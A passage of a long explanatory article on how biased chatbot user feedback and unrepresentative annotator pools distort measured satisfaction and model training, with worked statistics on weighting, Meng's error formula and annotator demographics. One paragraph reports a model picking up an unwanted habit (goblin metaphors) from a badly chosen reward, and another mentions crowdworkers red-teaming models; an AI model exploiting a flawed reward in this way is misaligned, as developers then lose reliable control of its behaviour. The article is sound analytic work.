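Suppose a developer uses the 2,000 ratings above to train a thumbs-up classifier like Meta's. The classifier receives the text, so it can distinguish the languages. Where it can't distinguish good responses from bad ones, it minimises its errors by predicting each language's average thumbs-up rate, 80% for English and 60% for Finnish. The corresponding log-odds scores are ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) ≈ 1.39 and ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.41. A Finnish response therefore has a baseline score almost one point lower than an English response, even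 if the model writes equally well in both languages.

Counting missing feedback as a negative rating can penalize responses in a language even if no one complained about them. If Finnish users gave hearts half as often as English users because they click less, the classifier would learn that Finnish responses are half as likely to receive one.

A constant penalty cancels out when the chatbot's training only compares Finnish responses with one another, but it can do harm when some of the candidate responses to a Finnish request are in English. In the ratings, people who write in Finnish nearly always get replies in Finnish, so the classifier can't learn whether disapproval goes with the language of the request or of the reply. If it attributes the disapproval to the reply's language, an English response can outscore a better Finnish one, and training will push the chatbot towards answering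 Finnish requests in English.

The penalty can also affect which data the developer keeps. A filter that keeps only responses with predicted approval above 70% would keep a typical English response and discard a typical Finnish one. The next model would train on fewer Finnish examples and might actually become worse in Finnish, which would lower its ratings further.

The developer could use new ratings to correct the problem, since Finnish users would presumably object to replies in English. But the developer has to look at Finnish ratings separately to see the problem. If Finnish supplies 2% of all ratings, a fall in Finnish approval from 60% to 40% lowers the overall figure by only 0.4 percentage points. If the Finnish users then leave, overall approval rises to 80%, higher than the 79.6% before the fall.

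I don't know of a well-documented case of this whole chain of events. According to a popular story, ChatGPT stopped answering in Croatian because Croatian users had downvoted too many of its responses. Ciklopea's *Lost in Translation*, a translation agency's blog post, repeats the story without a source, so it is hearsay.

The evidence is better for one part of this account, that a badly chosen reward can teach a model a habit its developer never wanted. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that the company unknowingly gave high rewards for metaphors with creatures while training a "Nerdy" personality, and that mentions of goblins spread from there. But that reward concerned a figure of speech, and OpenAI doesn't attribute it to ratings from users in any particular language.

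### Standardising within each language

One remedy is *within-group standardising*. The developer subtracts the language's average from each rating and divides the result by the language's standard deviation, which measures how spread out its ratings are. Counting thumbs up as 1 and thumbs down as 0 gives:

| | Average | Standard deviation | Thumbs up becomes | Thumbs down becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
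| English | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.5 | −2.0 |
| Finnish | 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.8 | −1.2 |

Standardising the ratings makes both languages average zero, which removes the penalty for Finnish. This is the right result if Finnish users are merely stricter, but if the model is worse in Finnish, it hides 20,000 extra bad responses.

Harzing and colleagues warn that researchers can rarely tell how much of a high average reflects habit and how much real opinion. They cite advice to standardise only when a questionnaire covers many different topics. Someone who gives high marks on dozens of unrelated questions probably has a habit of doing so, but users answer only one question with a thumbs button. Standardised ratings can still help a developer choose between two Finnish responses, but the developer shouldn't use them to decide whether Finnish needs more work.

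### Comparing within a user, or between two responses

A developer can also compare each user's ratings only with that user's other ratings. If someone gives thumbs up to half of the old model's responses and 70% of the new model's, their strictness is unlikely to explain the change. Researchers can do something similar with PRISM's slider scores by turning each participant's scores into a ranking.

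This approach leaves out everyone who has rated only once, so it gives heavy users even more influence. It also can't compare English with Finnish unless some people rate responses in both. Bilingual users could provide those ratings, but they may differ from people who speak only Finnish, and they may have different rating habits in each language.

Paired choices need only one answer from each person. If Finnish users would mark every response down by the same amount c, the difference between responses A and B is

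(A − c) − (B − c) = A − B

and the strictness disappears. Rankings have the same advantage, because everyone has the same places to hand out. Harzing and colleagues tested this by asking MBA students to choose and rank the best three of seven solutions to a management problem. Countries grouped together more as earlier research on culture would predict when the researchers used these rankings than when they used ratings on seven-point scales. That is modest support for ranking, since the rated questions concerned the students' ideal jobs, and the change of topic may explain some of the improvement.

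Adding points to the scale is a weaker remedy. When Harzing and colleagues moved from five points to seven, the statistic they used to measure differences between countries fell by 69% for midpoint answers and 43% for extreme ones, but by only 28% for agreement. The two surveys also used different students and somewhat different questions, so the longer scale may not explain all of the decrease.

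Paired choices don't show whether both responses were poor, so a chatbot could have excellent results in Finnish comparisons and still be much worse in Finnish than in English. The two responses also need to be in the same language, or the comparison will reintroduce the language effect.

### Anchoring vignettes

*Anchoring vignettes* are fixed examples that everyone rates in addition to their own responses, to show how each person uses the scale. Suppose one user gives her own response three stars and two fixed examples two and four stars. Another user gives his own response four stars and the same examples three and five. Both rate their own response between the two examples, so they probably have similar opinions of their responses even though their ratings differ.

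To compare thumbs ratings, the developer could show both language groups the same satisfactory responses in translation. If English users approve of all of them and Finnish users approve of 75%, Finnish users are stricter. Assuming that nobody approves of a bad response, the developer can correct the Finnish approval rate of 60% by dividing it by 0.75, which gives 80%.

Vignettes alone can't tell a worse model from a difference in who chooses to rate, because Finnish users would approve of all the fixed examples in both cases. The random-request test can. If everyone answers, the two tests together produce a different pattern for each explanation:

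| Explanation | Finnish approval of the fixed examples | Finnish approval when users are asked at random |
|---|---|---|
| The model is worse in Finnish | 100% | 60% |
| Finnish users are stricter with the button | 75% | 60% |
| Different people choose to rate | 100% | 80% |

Real results will be less tidy, partly because vignettes depend on two assumptions. The first is that people judge the fixed examples by the same standard as the answers to their own questions, though they may care less about an answer to someone else's. The second is that the examples are equally good in both languages. Finnish users would look strict if the translation were clumsy, or if an example explained American tax law and so was no use in Finland.

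Adjusting ratings with vignettes can also remove differences that a developer should keep. If Finnish users approve of fewer examples because they dislike chatty answers, their ratings reflect what they want from a chatbot. Dividing by 0.75 would remove that preference as if it were only a difference in how they use the button. Asking some of them to explain their ratings in their own language would help to distinguish preferences from button habits.

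Vignettes take up users' time, and the useful ones include mediocre responses that users did not request, so showing them to a small recruited sample in each language is better than showing them to everyone in the live product. Paying the recruited users may make them more patient or more generous than the users who normally give ratings, so the developer should also check whether recruited users rate their own conversations as other users do.

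## Correcting user feedback with survey weights

A developer who has only voluntary ratings can still correct for overrepresented users and tasks with *survey weighting*, which counts some answers more than others so that the sample matches the target population. For example, a pollster who reaches too few young people gives each young person's answer extra weight.

Suppose a chatbot answers 100,000 messages in a week. Twenty percent of them are about coding, but programmers give feedback more often than other users.

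| | Messages | Ratings | Positive ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 20,000 | 700 | 280 (40%) |
| Everyday use | 80,000 | 300 | 240 (80%) |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 | 520 (52%) |

The raw approval rate is 52%, mostly because of coding.

### Post-stratification

In *post-stratification*, the developer divides the messages into groups, calculates the approval rate in each group and averages those rates according to the groups' shares of all messages:

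estimate = sum of (group's share of messages × group's approval rate)

= 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 80% = 72%

This is the same as weighting each rating by its group's share of messages divided by that group's share of ratings. A coding rating counts as 0.2 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.29 ratings, and an everyday rating counts as 0.8 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 2.67 ratings.

The method assumes that, within each group, rated responses are as satisfactory as unrated ones. If so, the 72% estimate is correct apart from random error.

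Weighting only helps if the groups differ in both how often they rate and how satisfied they are. If approval were 70% for coding and everyday use alike, weighting would leave the average at 70% and make it less precise. With these weights, the 1,000 ratings carry about as much information as 457 equally weighted ones. (The calculation is the one for heavy users, with weights in place of each user's number of ratings.)

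### Raking

Post-stratification needs some ratings in every group. Ten tasks, 20 languages, two plans and three devices make 1,200 combinations, so 1,000 ratings would leave many of them empty. *Raking* needs only the totals for each trait. The developer adjusts the weights to match the totals for one trait, then does the same for the next. Each adjustment usually changes the totals for the earlier traits, so the developer repeats the process until all the traits match.

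Suppose 40% of the chatbot's messages come from desktop computers and 60% from phones. The table shows how each step changes the weight of each kind of rating.

| | Coding, desktop | Coding, phone | Everyday, desktop | Everyday, phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ratings | 60% | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| After matching tasks | 17.1% | 2.9% | 40% | 40% |
| After matching devices | 12% | 4% | 28% | 56% |
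| After repeating until both match | 14.7% | 5.3% | 25.3% | 54.7% |

After the first round, coding has 16% of the weight instead of 20%, so the developer has to adjust for tasks again.

Raking preserves the link between tasks and devices in the original ratings. Here, the odds that a coding rating came from a desktop are six times the odds for an everyday rating, both before and after raking. If the link among all messages is stronger or weaker than this, raking will give combinations of task and device the wrong weights, even though the totals for each task and each device match. Like post-stratification, raking also assumes that people who rate are typical of their group.

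### Inverse-probability weighting

*Inverse-probability weighting* starts from each response's chance of getting a rating. If a response had a 1 in 100 chance, its rating stands for 100 responses. The estimate is

sum of (y ÷ π) ÷ sum of (1 ÷ π)

where y is 1 for a thumbs up and 0 for a thumbs down, π is the chance that the response would get a rating, and the sums cover all the ratings. In the example, π is 3.5% for coding and 0.375% for everyday use, so each coding rating stands for about 29 responses and each everyday rating for about 267. The result is 72% again, because calculating one chance per group amounts to post-stratification.

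This method has the advantage that a regression can estimate π, the chance that a response gets rated, from many traits at once, including ones that don't form natural groups, such as the response's length. The weighted estimate is right only if the regression estimates π correctly, every response had some chance of being rated, and satisfaction doesn't affect that chance among responses with the same traits.

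Small errors in estimating π can have large effects. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, warns that underestimating π can give one answer an enormous weight. If the regression puts a response's chance of being rated at 1 in 10,000 when it was 1 in 1,000, the rating counts ten times as much as it should. Capping the weights limits this problem but brings back some of the original bias. If a response appeared without a feedback button, its chance of being rated was zero, and no weight can make up for its absence.

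### Multilevel regression with post-stratification

*Multilevel regression with post-stratification* (MRP) handles groups with few ratings by borrowing information from the others. It has three steps:

1. Fit a regression that predicts satisfaction from traits such as task, language and plan.
2. Use it to predict satisfaction for every combination of traits, including those with no ratings.
3. Average the predictions according to the number of messages in each combination.

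A simple version of the regression is

ln[θ ÷ (1 − θ)] = overall level + task effect + language effect + plan effect

where θ is the share of satisfied users in a combination. The final estimate is the sum of N × θ over all combinations, divided by the total number of messages, where N is the number of messages in each combination.

The regression is "multilevel" because it assumes that the task effects come from one shared distribution and the language effects from another. It therefore pulls estimates based on little data towards the average. Suppose Finnish tax questions have four ratings, all negative. Post-stratification would put approval at 0%. If average approval is 72% and the model gives that average the weight of 20 ratings, its estimate is (20 × 72% + 4 × 0%) ÷ 24 = 60%. With 400 negative ratings, the estimate would be about 3%.

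MRP still assumes that the people who rate are typical of others with the same traits. Its estimates also depend on the form of the regression. The version above assumes that switching from English to Finnish changes the log-odds of satisfaction by the same amount for coding as for poetry, which may be false.

### The same ratings can fit very different levels of satisfaction

All four methods correct for traits that the developer has recorded, but not for satisfaction itself. Within the coding group, for example, dissatisfied programmers may be more likely to give feedback than satisfied ones, and the weights would not adjust for this.

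If we knew the selection ratio r, we could use it to correct each group's thumbs-up rate before weighting. Suppose dissatisfied users in both groups are three times as likely to rate as satisfied users. The odds of satisfaction are then three times the odds of a thumbs up, which raises estimated satisfaction from 40% to 67% for coding and from 80% to 92% for everyday use. The weighted average is 87%.

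| Selection ratio within both groups | True satisfaction |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 58% |
| 1 | 72% |
| 2 | 83% |
| 3 | 87% |
| 5 | 92% |

The same 1,000 ratings are consistent with every row. Adding more traits to the weights would help only if those traits explained why dissatisfied users rate more. For example, the ratio might be high because long conversations are more frustrating and more likely to get a rating. Weighting by length would then remove part of the problem. If people rate because they are annoyed, weighting by traits in the log probably won't remove the problem.

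### Meng's formula for the error

Meng gives an exact formula for the error in the average of any sample, random or not:

**sample average − population average = ρ × √[(1 − f) ÷ f] × σ**

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, which for ratings is the response rate. σ is the standard deviation in the population, which is √[q × (1 − q)] if a share q of responses satisfy the user. Meng calls ρ the *data defect correlation*. For ratings, it is the correlation across all responses between satisfying the user and getting a rating.

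The formula follows from the definition of a correlation. The error of the sample average equals the covariance between whether users rate and how satisfied they are, divided by f. That covariance is ρ × √[f × (1 − f)] × σ, and dividing it by f gives the formula. The formula assumes only that the ratings reflect what users really think.

Suppose 83% of a chatbot's responses satisfy the user, 0.6% get a rating (the rate for Cider Chat) and ρ is −0.05. The error is

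−0.05 × √(0.994 ÷ 0.006) × √(0.83 × 0.17) ≈ −0.05 × 12.9 × 0.376 ≈ −0.24

The ratings would show 59% approval, 24 points too low. At such a low response rate, even a correlation of −0.05 means that dissatisfied users rate about 1.5% of responses and satisfied users about 0.4%, a selection ratio of 3.4.

Meng also calculates how many randomly chosen answers would be as accurate as the sample. Unless the sample covers almost nobody or almost everybody, this *effective sample size* is very close to

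[f ÷ (1 − f)] ÷ ρ² = (0.006 ÷ 0.994) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 2.4

So the ratings give an estimate about as accurate as two randomly sampled ratings would. The formula doesn't include the number of ratings, so this is true whether the developer has 6,000 ratings from a million messages or 600,000 from a hundred million. With the larger set, the usual margin of error would shrink from 1.2 points to 0.12, but the estimate would still be 24 points too low. Meng calls this growing confidence in a wrong estimate the *Big Data Paradox*.

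For example, he used a large survey on the 2016 US presidential election to estimate a ρ of about −0.005 for stated intention to vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be only as accurate as a random sample of 400.

Meng could estimate ρ because the election revealed the true result. The sample alone isn't enough to estimate it, because everyone in the sample answered. A chatbot developer has no known true result to compare user feedback with, so needs something like the random-request test.

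For a weighted average, ρ in the formula becomes the correlation between satisfaction and each response's weight, with unrated responses given a weight of zero. The middle term becomes √[(1 − f + CV²) ÷ f], where CV is the standard deviation of the rated responses' weights divided by their average. In the coding example, uneven weights make this term about 1.5 times as large, so weighting reduces the error only if it cuts ρ by more than about a third.

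If true satisfaction is 87%, weighting reduces ρ from about −0.11 to −0.03 and the error from 35 points to 15. Even after this large improvement, the 1,000 weighted ratings estimate satisfaction only about as accurately as five random ones.

### The vaccine surveys of 2021

Vaccination surveys offer a rare chance to check survey weighting, because health authorities counted the doses. In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared three online surveys with figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

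| Survey | Typical number of answers | Main weighting traits | Overestimate in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | Age, gender, state | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | Age, sex, state, education, race, household size | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | Age, gender, education, race, region, income, often partisanship | 4 points |

The smallest survey was the most accurate, and its 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. In April 2021, Delphi-Facebook's estimate was about as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than ten people.

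Missing weights explain part of this failure. Delphi-Facebook didn't weight by education, and its sample underrepresented people without a college degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated. But Household Pulse did weight by education, which raised people with no more than a high school education from 14% of its respondents to 39%, their share of American adults. Its estimate was still far too high, plausibly because vaccinated people were more likely to answer than unvaccinated people with the same education. Annoyed programmers may likewise be more likely to click than satisfied ones.

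Recruitment seems to have mattered more than the choice of weights. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one Axios-Ipsos wave using only age and gender, its error rose by one point, to about two points, while Delphi-Facebook was off by 11 points at the time. Ipsos recruited its panel by mail from a list of home addresses and gave tablets and internet access to people who had none.

The errors of the two large surveys grew between January and May, so the surveys also exaggerated the rise in vaccination. They might have tracked the rise correctly if their bias had stayed constant. Month-to-month changes in a developer's weighted approval figures could mislead in the same way if the bias in user feedback changes. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues, argues that ρ alone isn't enough to judge whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends, and that ρ leaves out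 errors other than sampling bias. Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of ρ also include measurement error. Some of the gap could come from wording, since Axios-Ipsos asked whether people knew anyone who had received the vaccine, with "Yes, I have" as one possible answer.

The pattern also appears in India, where a weighted survey with a median of 25,000 answers overestimated vaccination by 37 points on average, compared with 14 for a survey of about 2,700, according to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*. Small surveys can also be inaccurate. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with a benchmark for the vaccination rate and found a median error of 9.8 points.

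### A test on simulated chatbot feedback

Morandi and Viswanathan tested several corrections on simulated feedback, where they knew the true answer. They took 5,000 prompts with four responses each from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored chatbot responses from 1 to 10. They counted a response as satisfactory if it scored at least 7, so the true share of satisfactory responses was 62.5%.

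Next, they used software to sort the prompts into 18 topics by meaning. For each topic, they picked a random rate, between 2% and 12%, at which users rated satisfactory responses. For unsatisfactory responses, they multiplied that rate by a random factor between 1 and 10. The simulated users always rated correctly, so every error in the results comes from who rated or from the correction method.

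| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 62.5% | |
| Plain share of positive ratings | 26% | |
| Inverse-probability weights by topic | 38% | |
| Multilevel model, satisfaction doesn't affect rating | 36% | 33–40% |
| Multilevel model, same two rating rates for all topics | 85% | 83–86% |
| Single model with no topics | 37% | 19–59% |
| Multilevel model, rates vary by topic, weak assumptions | 30% | 14–53% |
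| Same model, stronger assumptions about the rates | 55% | 38–72% |

Weighting by topic removed about a third of the error. The weights assume that dissatisfied users are no more likely to rate than satisfied users within each topic. In a version of the simulation where satisfaction had no effect on rating, the weighted estimate missed the truth by only 0.2 points. It missed by 12 points when the effect of satisfaction could reach a factor of 3, and by 31 points when it could reach a factor of 30.

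Under the best model's assumptions, users rate about 7% of satisfactory responses and are about 2.5 times as likely to rate unsatisfactory ones, with a fairly wide range around both numbers. Morandi and Viswanathan repeated the simulation 50 times with new rating rates, and the model's intervals contained the true share of satisfactory responses every time. But the intervals were typically 40 percentage points wide, and an interval of 38% to 72% doesn't establish whether most responses were satisfactory.

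A developer couldn't have picked this model by checking how well it fitted the clicks, because the model that ignored satisfaction predicted them about equally well. Yet that model's estimate of quality was 18 points lower.

There are several reasons to expect worse results in a live product. The simulated users' ratings were copies of GPT-4's scores, which Morandi and Viswanathan acknowledge have biases, so the experiment doesn't test whether people were satisfied. The simulated response rate was about 17%, far above Cider Chat's 0.6%. The researchers also dropped the 49% of responses that the software couldn't assign to a topic. A live product's target population would include those unusual requests, so leaving them out would make the estimate too high if chatbots handle them worse than common ones.

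The best model's starting assumptions were also close to the simulator's settings. The simulator's rating rates for satisfactory responses averaged 7%, the value at the centre of the model's assumption. The factor for unsatisfactory responses had a median of about 3.2, close to the assumed 2.5. Morandi and Viswanathan say they calibrated the 7% on data from the simulator, a source that an operator of a real chatbot doesn't have.

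They propose a shortcut for operators: assume that half of all responses are satisfactory, in which case r is simply the number of thumbs down divided by the number of thumbs up. In their simulation, this would give 2.8, when the overall ratio was really about 4.7. Putting the shortcut into the formula for the selection ratio shows what is wrong with it. If a share p of the ratings are positive,

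odds(q) = [(1 − p) ÷ p] × [p ÷ (1 − p)] = 1

so q is always 50%, whatever users clicked. The full model allows a range of ratios and so needn't return exactly 50%, but the centre of that range still depends on a guess about the quality it is meant to measure.

Morandi and Viswanathan reply that the guess hardly matters, because the ratio changes little for any quality between 30% and 70%, which they consider wider than the reasonable range for a commercial product. By their own figures, though, a dashboard with two thumbs down for every thumbs up would fit ratios from 0.9 to 4.7 across that range. The supposed 83% quality of their live deployment, which they take from Gupta and Morandi (2025), *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization*, is also outside it.

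### HUMAINE: recruiting first, then weighting

A developer can also choose which people to ask before collecting their opinions, then use weights to correct for the differences that remain. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) uses this approach in HUMAINE, a comparison of 28 chatbots by the recruitment website Prolific.

A total of 23,404 paid participants in the United States and Britain each talked with two unnamed models side by side. They chose their own topics and sent at least three messages, each of which went to both models. They then picked an overall winner or called a tie, and did the same for four narrower qualities, such as communication style.

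The researchers recruited participants for 22 groups based on country and either age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Each group supplied 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons, and one person could take part in several groups. A language model checked for lazy answers, and participants had to leave after three warnings, which happened to fewer than 1.6% of them.

The analysis is a form of MRP for paired choices. It gives each chatbot a baseline skill, plus adjustments for how each age, ethnic and political group differs from the average. The researchers then average the adjustments using each group's share of the population:

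population skill = baseline + (1 ÷ √3) × (weighted age adjustment + weighted ethnicity adjustment + weighted politics adjustment)

The factor 1 ÷ √3 keeps the three adjustments together on the same scale as one.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. On average, a model's rank among judges in one age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

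These shifts show that weights could change a ranking, but Petrova and colleagues publish only the weighted ranking, so it is unclear how much the weights changed it. For age, the effect was probably small, because recruitment had already produced groups of similar size. Suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons among the youngest group, 52% in the middle group and 44% among the oldest. Three equal groups would give it 52% overall, and weighting them to a population that is 28% young and 39% old would give it 51%. If 70% of the judges had been young and 10% old, as they might be among volunteers, the unweighted figure would be 57%. Weighting by ethnicity may have had a larger effect, since similar-sized samples over-represent small ethnic groups, but ethnicity also affected the rankings least.

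The statistical model adds up the effects of age, ethnicity and politics, so it can't represent an opinion that is common only among, say, older Democrats. Petrova and colleagues checked this assumption by looking at how often different groups called a tie, but not at which model they preferred. Specific combinations of traits accounted for 7% to 50% of the variation, depending on the country and the pair of traits. The highest figure was for politics and ethnicity in Britain, where one combination had only 26 observations, so some of that 50% is probably noise.

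The political weights are also doubtful. Petrova and colleagues describe their population shares as census data, but Bradley and colleagues note that US census agencies may not ask about political preference and that there is no undisputed benchmark for partisanship. Nor can the weights correct for differences between Prolific's members and other people of the same age, ethnicity and politics. A 60-year-old who does paid studies online is probably more comfortable with computers than most 60-year-olds, and may want different things from a chatbot.

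## Checking whom the paid annotators represent

Weights like HUMAINE's can rebalance the groups in a sample, but they can't supply the opinions of people nobody recruited. A developer who relies on annotators therefore needs to know who they are. Companies published some of this information up to 2022 and have published much less since.

### What developers have disclosed

Early papers on human feedback often included a survey of the annotators. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reported that its labelers varied in age and nationality but were more likely to be White and American. It argued that people affected by a model should be among those who label its data. Google's *LaMDA* (2022) acknowledged that its crowdworkers might not fully reflect its users, partly because so many were aged 25 to 34.

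The best-known paid annotators are the roughly 40 contractors who trained InstructGPT, but only 19 of them answered the voluntary survey by Ouyang and colleagues. The reported percentages correspond to four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries. About three quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or older, and 89% had a degree. One respondent accounts for about five percentage points in most of these figures, and the contractors who didn't answer could have been quite different.

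Ouyang and colleagues chose these contractors partly for agreeing with them. Candidates ranked responses and flagged sensitive content, and the researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own answers on both tasks. The researchers could not legally hire by demographic group, so they asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. This screening probably made the team more careful about offensive content, but it may also have excluded people whose views differed from the researchers'.

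Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether their results depended on which labelers they had chosen. Labelers who had not been screened or produced any training data had similar preferences. Reward models trained on data from four fifths of the labelers predicted those labelers' choices 72% of the time and the remaining labelers' choices 70% of the time, which is good evidence that the models hadn't just learned the quirks of a few individuals. These tests provide little evidence about people outside the pool, because the unscreened labelers came from the same two vendors.

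Anthropic's annotators that year were all in the United States. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers talked with models and picked the better of two responses at each turn. Chalkidis (2025) reports in *Decoding Alignment* that 68% of the crowdworkers were White, about 80% were 45 or younger, and over 70% had a degree.

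*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes another group, 324 American crowdworkers who tried to provoke Anthropic's models into harmful responses. Of the 115 who answered a survey, about two thirds had a degree, twice the share in the population. Only one identified as Hispanic, compared with nearly a fifth of Americans. Each respondent appears under a single ethnicity, so some Hispanic people may have chosen "White" instead, but the gap is still large.

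Chalkidis looked for similar details in the documentation for six model families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The audit covers models up to GPT-5, from August 2025. Only the 2022 papers give detailed demographics. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic says several "data work platforms" recruit and manage its annotators. Google says it considers gender, age and ethnic diversity for "certain" data projects. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, but did not publish how many people made them or who they were.

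Anyone who relies on a newer model should therefore ask the developer how many people judged its responses, where they live, how old they are, and what share of the judgments came from the busiest few annotators. Without those answers, there is no good reason to assume that today's pools match the 2022 figures.

### Comparing annotators with users

We know more about chatbot users, at least those who use ChatGPT. Chatterji and colleagues had the first names of a random sample of over 1.1 million users, and the ages that some users had reported. OpenAI now updates similar figures in its Signals data, which run to September 2026.

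| | InstructGPT labelers (19 answers) | Anthropic's red team (115 answers) | ChatGPT users (mid-2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50% men, 44% women | 47% men, 52% women | 48% typically masculine names |
| Young adults | 26% aged 18–24 | None aged 18–24 | 46% of messages from people aged 18–25 |
| Country | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American | All in the United States | Worldwide, with fast growth in middle-income countries |
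| Purpose of requests | 57% open-ended writing or brainstorming | Provoking harmful responses | 73% of messages unrelated to work |

Both pools look roughly like today's users in gender, but Anthropic's red team was much older than the people who send most of ChatGPT's messages. The age comparison is rough because the annotator figures count people, while the user figure counts messages and leaves out anyone who did not report an age.

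The Signals data have similar limits. They cover personal accounts but not enterprise ones, so they probably underrepresent business users. They also rank countries by messages per person, which doesn't show each country's share of users. A small country could rank first and still supply very few users.

National surveys are a useful check because they also reach people who don't use chatbots. Chatterji and colleagues cite one by Bick and colleagues, in which 28% of American adults said they used ChatGPT in late 2024. They also cite studies of representative American samples, which found that men, young people and graduates were more likely than others to use generative AI. The finding about men conflicts somewhat with the even split between male and female first names. But those studies cover all generative AI tools in one country, whereas the names come from ChatGPT users around the world,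 so both findings could be right. A developer who wants annotators to resemble users should use figures for the relevant product and country.

If graduates are more likely to use chatbots, an annotator pool full of graduates may be closer to current users than to the general public. Whether that's a flaw depends on the target population. It would be a flaw if the developer wanted to know what the letting agency's tenants think of the letters they receive.

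*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) argues that feedback has become much more diverse since OpenAI opened it to users in 193 countries. Many more kinds of people can now give feedback than a team of 40 could include, but nobody outside OpenAI can see how many ratings come from each country.

### The arithmetic of small pools

Even a perfectly random pool will miss some groups if it is small. Suppose a group makes up a share g of users, and the developer recruits n annotators at random from those users. The chance that the pool contains nobody from the group is

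(1 − g)ⁿ

If a group makes up 5% of users, the chance that a pool of 40 annotators drawn at random includes none of its members is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. There is a further 27% chance that the pool includes exactly one, whose quirks would then be treated as typical of the group.

| Group's share of users | Missing from 5 annotators | Missing from 40 | Missing from 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 1.5% | Almost 0% |
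| 5% | 77% | 13% | Almost 0% |
| 1% | 95% | 67% | 5% |

The column for five annotators is relevant even to projects that hire many more, because a few people can supply much of the data. *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI project on answering questions with a web browser, had 56 contractors, but the top five supplied about half of the data. By the formula for heavy users, this is equivalent to having at most 18 equally active contractors. In Anthropic's red team, about 50 of the 324 workers made 80% of the attacks.

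Real pools are not random samples of users, so coverage error can make the true chance of missing a group far higher.

Including a group among the annotators also doesn't mean the model will serve it. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. Suppose 80% of a religious minority prefer the religious reply, compared with 40% of everyone else. If the minority makes up 5% of the annotator pool, as it does of users, the religious reply gets 42% of the votes and the reward model learns to prefer the secular one. The vote would tie only if the minority made up a quarter of the pool. To serve both groups, the developer needs a model that can tell which reply a user wants, or that asks.

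### Whose opinions the models express

If annotators pass their preferences on to models, they might pass on their politics too. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls. They treated the probability a model assigned to each answer as the share of a population choosing it, then compared these shares with those of various groups of Americans.

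Their measure depends on how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one set of answers into the other. Suppose a question has four answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". A group splits 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% across them, and a model splits 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Adding up the gaps between the running totals gives

|0.1 − 0.4| + |0.3 − 0.7| + |0.6 − 0.9| = 1

The largest possible distance on four answers is 3, so the similarity is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. Identical answers would score 1. The model's similarity to the group is the average over all the questions.

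Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's models tuned with human feedback expressed opinions closest to those of liberal, well-educated and higher-income Americans. The models poorly reflected the opinions of some other groups, including Americans aged 65 or over. These models were from the GPT-3 generation, so the result does not describe current chatbots.

It would be easy to blame the annotators, since most of those in the InstructGPT survey had degrees and none were 65 or older. But the survey didn't ask about politics, religion or income. Only three of the people who gave a nationality were American, so American party labels may not even describe the pool well. At least four things could have produced the lean, and telling them apart requires changing one while keeping the others fixed:

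| Possible cause | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Annotators' own views | Have a different group judge the same responses under the same guidelines |
| Guidelines | Give the same annotators different guidelines |
| Text the model first learned from | Compare the model's answers before and after tuning |
| Responses on offer | Let the same annotators choose from a more varied set |

Ouyang and colleagues likewise said that their model was aligned with the preferences of the researchers who wrote the instructions, as well as those of the labelers.

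Poll questions are also a weak test because users rarely ask a chatbot multiple-choice questions. Zhang and colleagues used open-ended answers instead. They wrote 60 everyday requests, such as asking for travel recommendations, and prepared responses that reflected different values. For most requests, the responses ranged either from traditional to secular or from emphasizing economic and physical security to emphasizing individual autonomy. YouGov, a polling company, then recruited nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of the requests and chose among four responses to each.

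People in every country varied widely, with most near the middle of both scales. But when 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their responses leaned towards secular values and autonomy. The models' range covered only 41% of people's scores.

That figure is rough. Each person's position on a scale rests on about seven choices, so some of the spread among people is chance. GPT-4o, which classified the models' responses, was right 80% to 91% of the time on examples with known labels. Still, the lean is too consistent for random errors to explain. It supports the earlier finding that models reflect some groups better than others, although these scales don't measure support for a political party.

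The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models gave more traditional responses. Annotators' views alone don't obviously explain why the lean would vary with the language of the request. The text that models learned from in each language may partly explain this, or tuning that relies mostly on English examples may have less effect in Hindi.

### What annotators never get to choose

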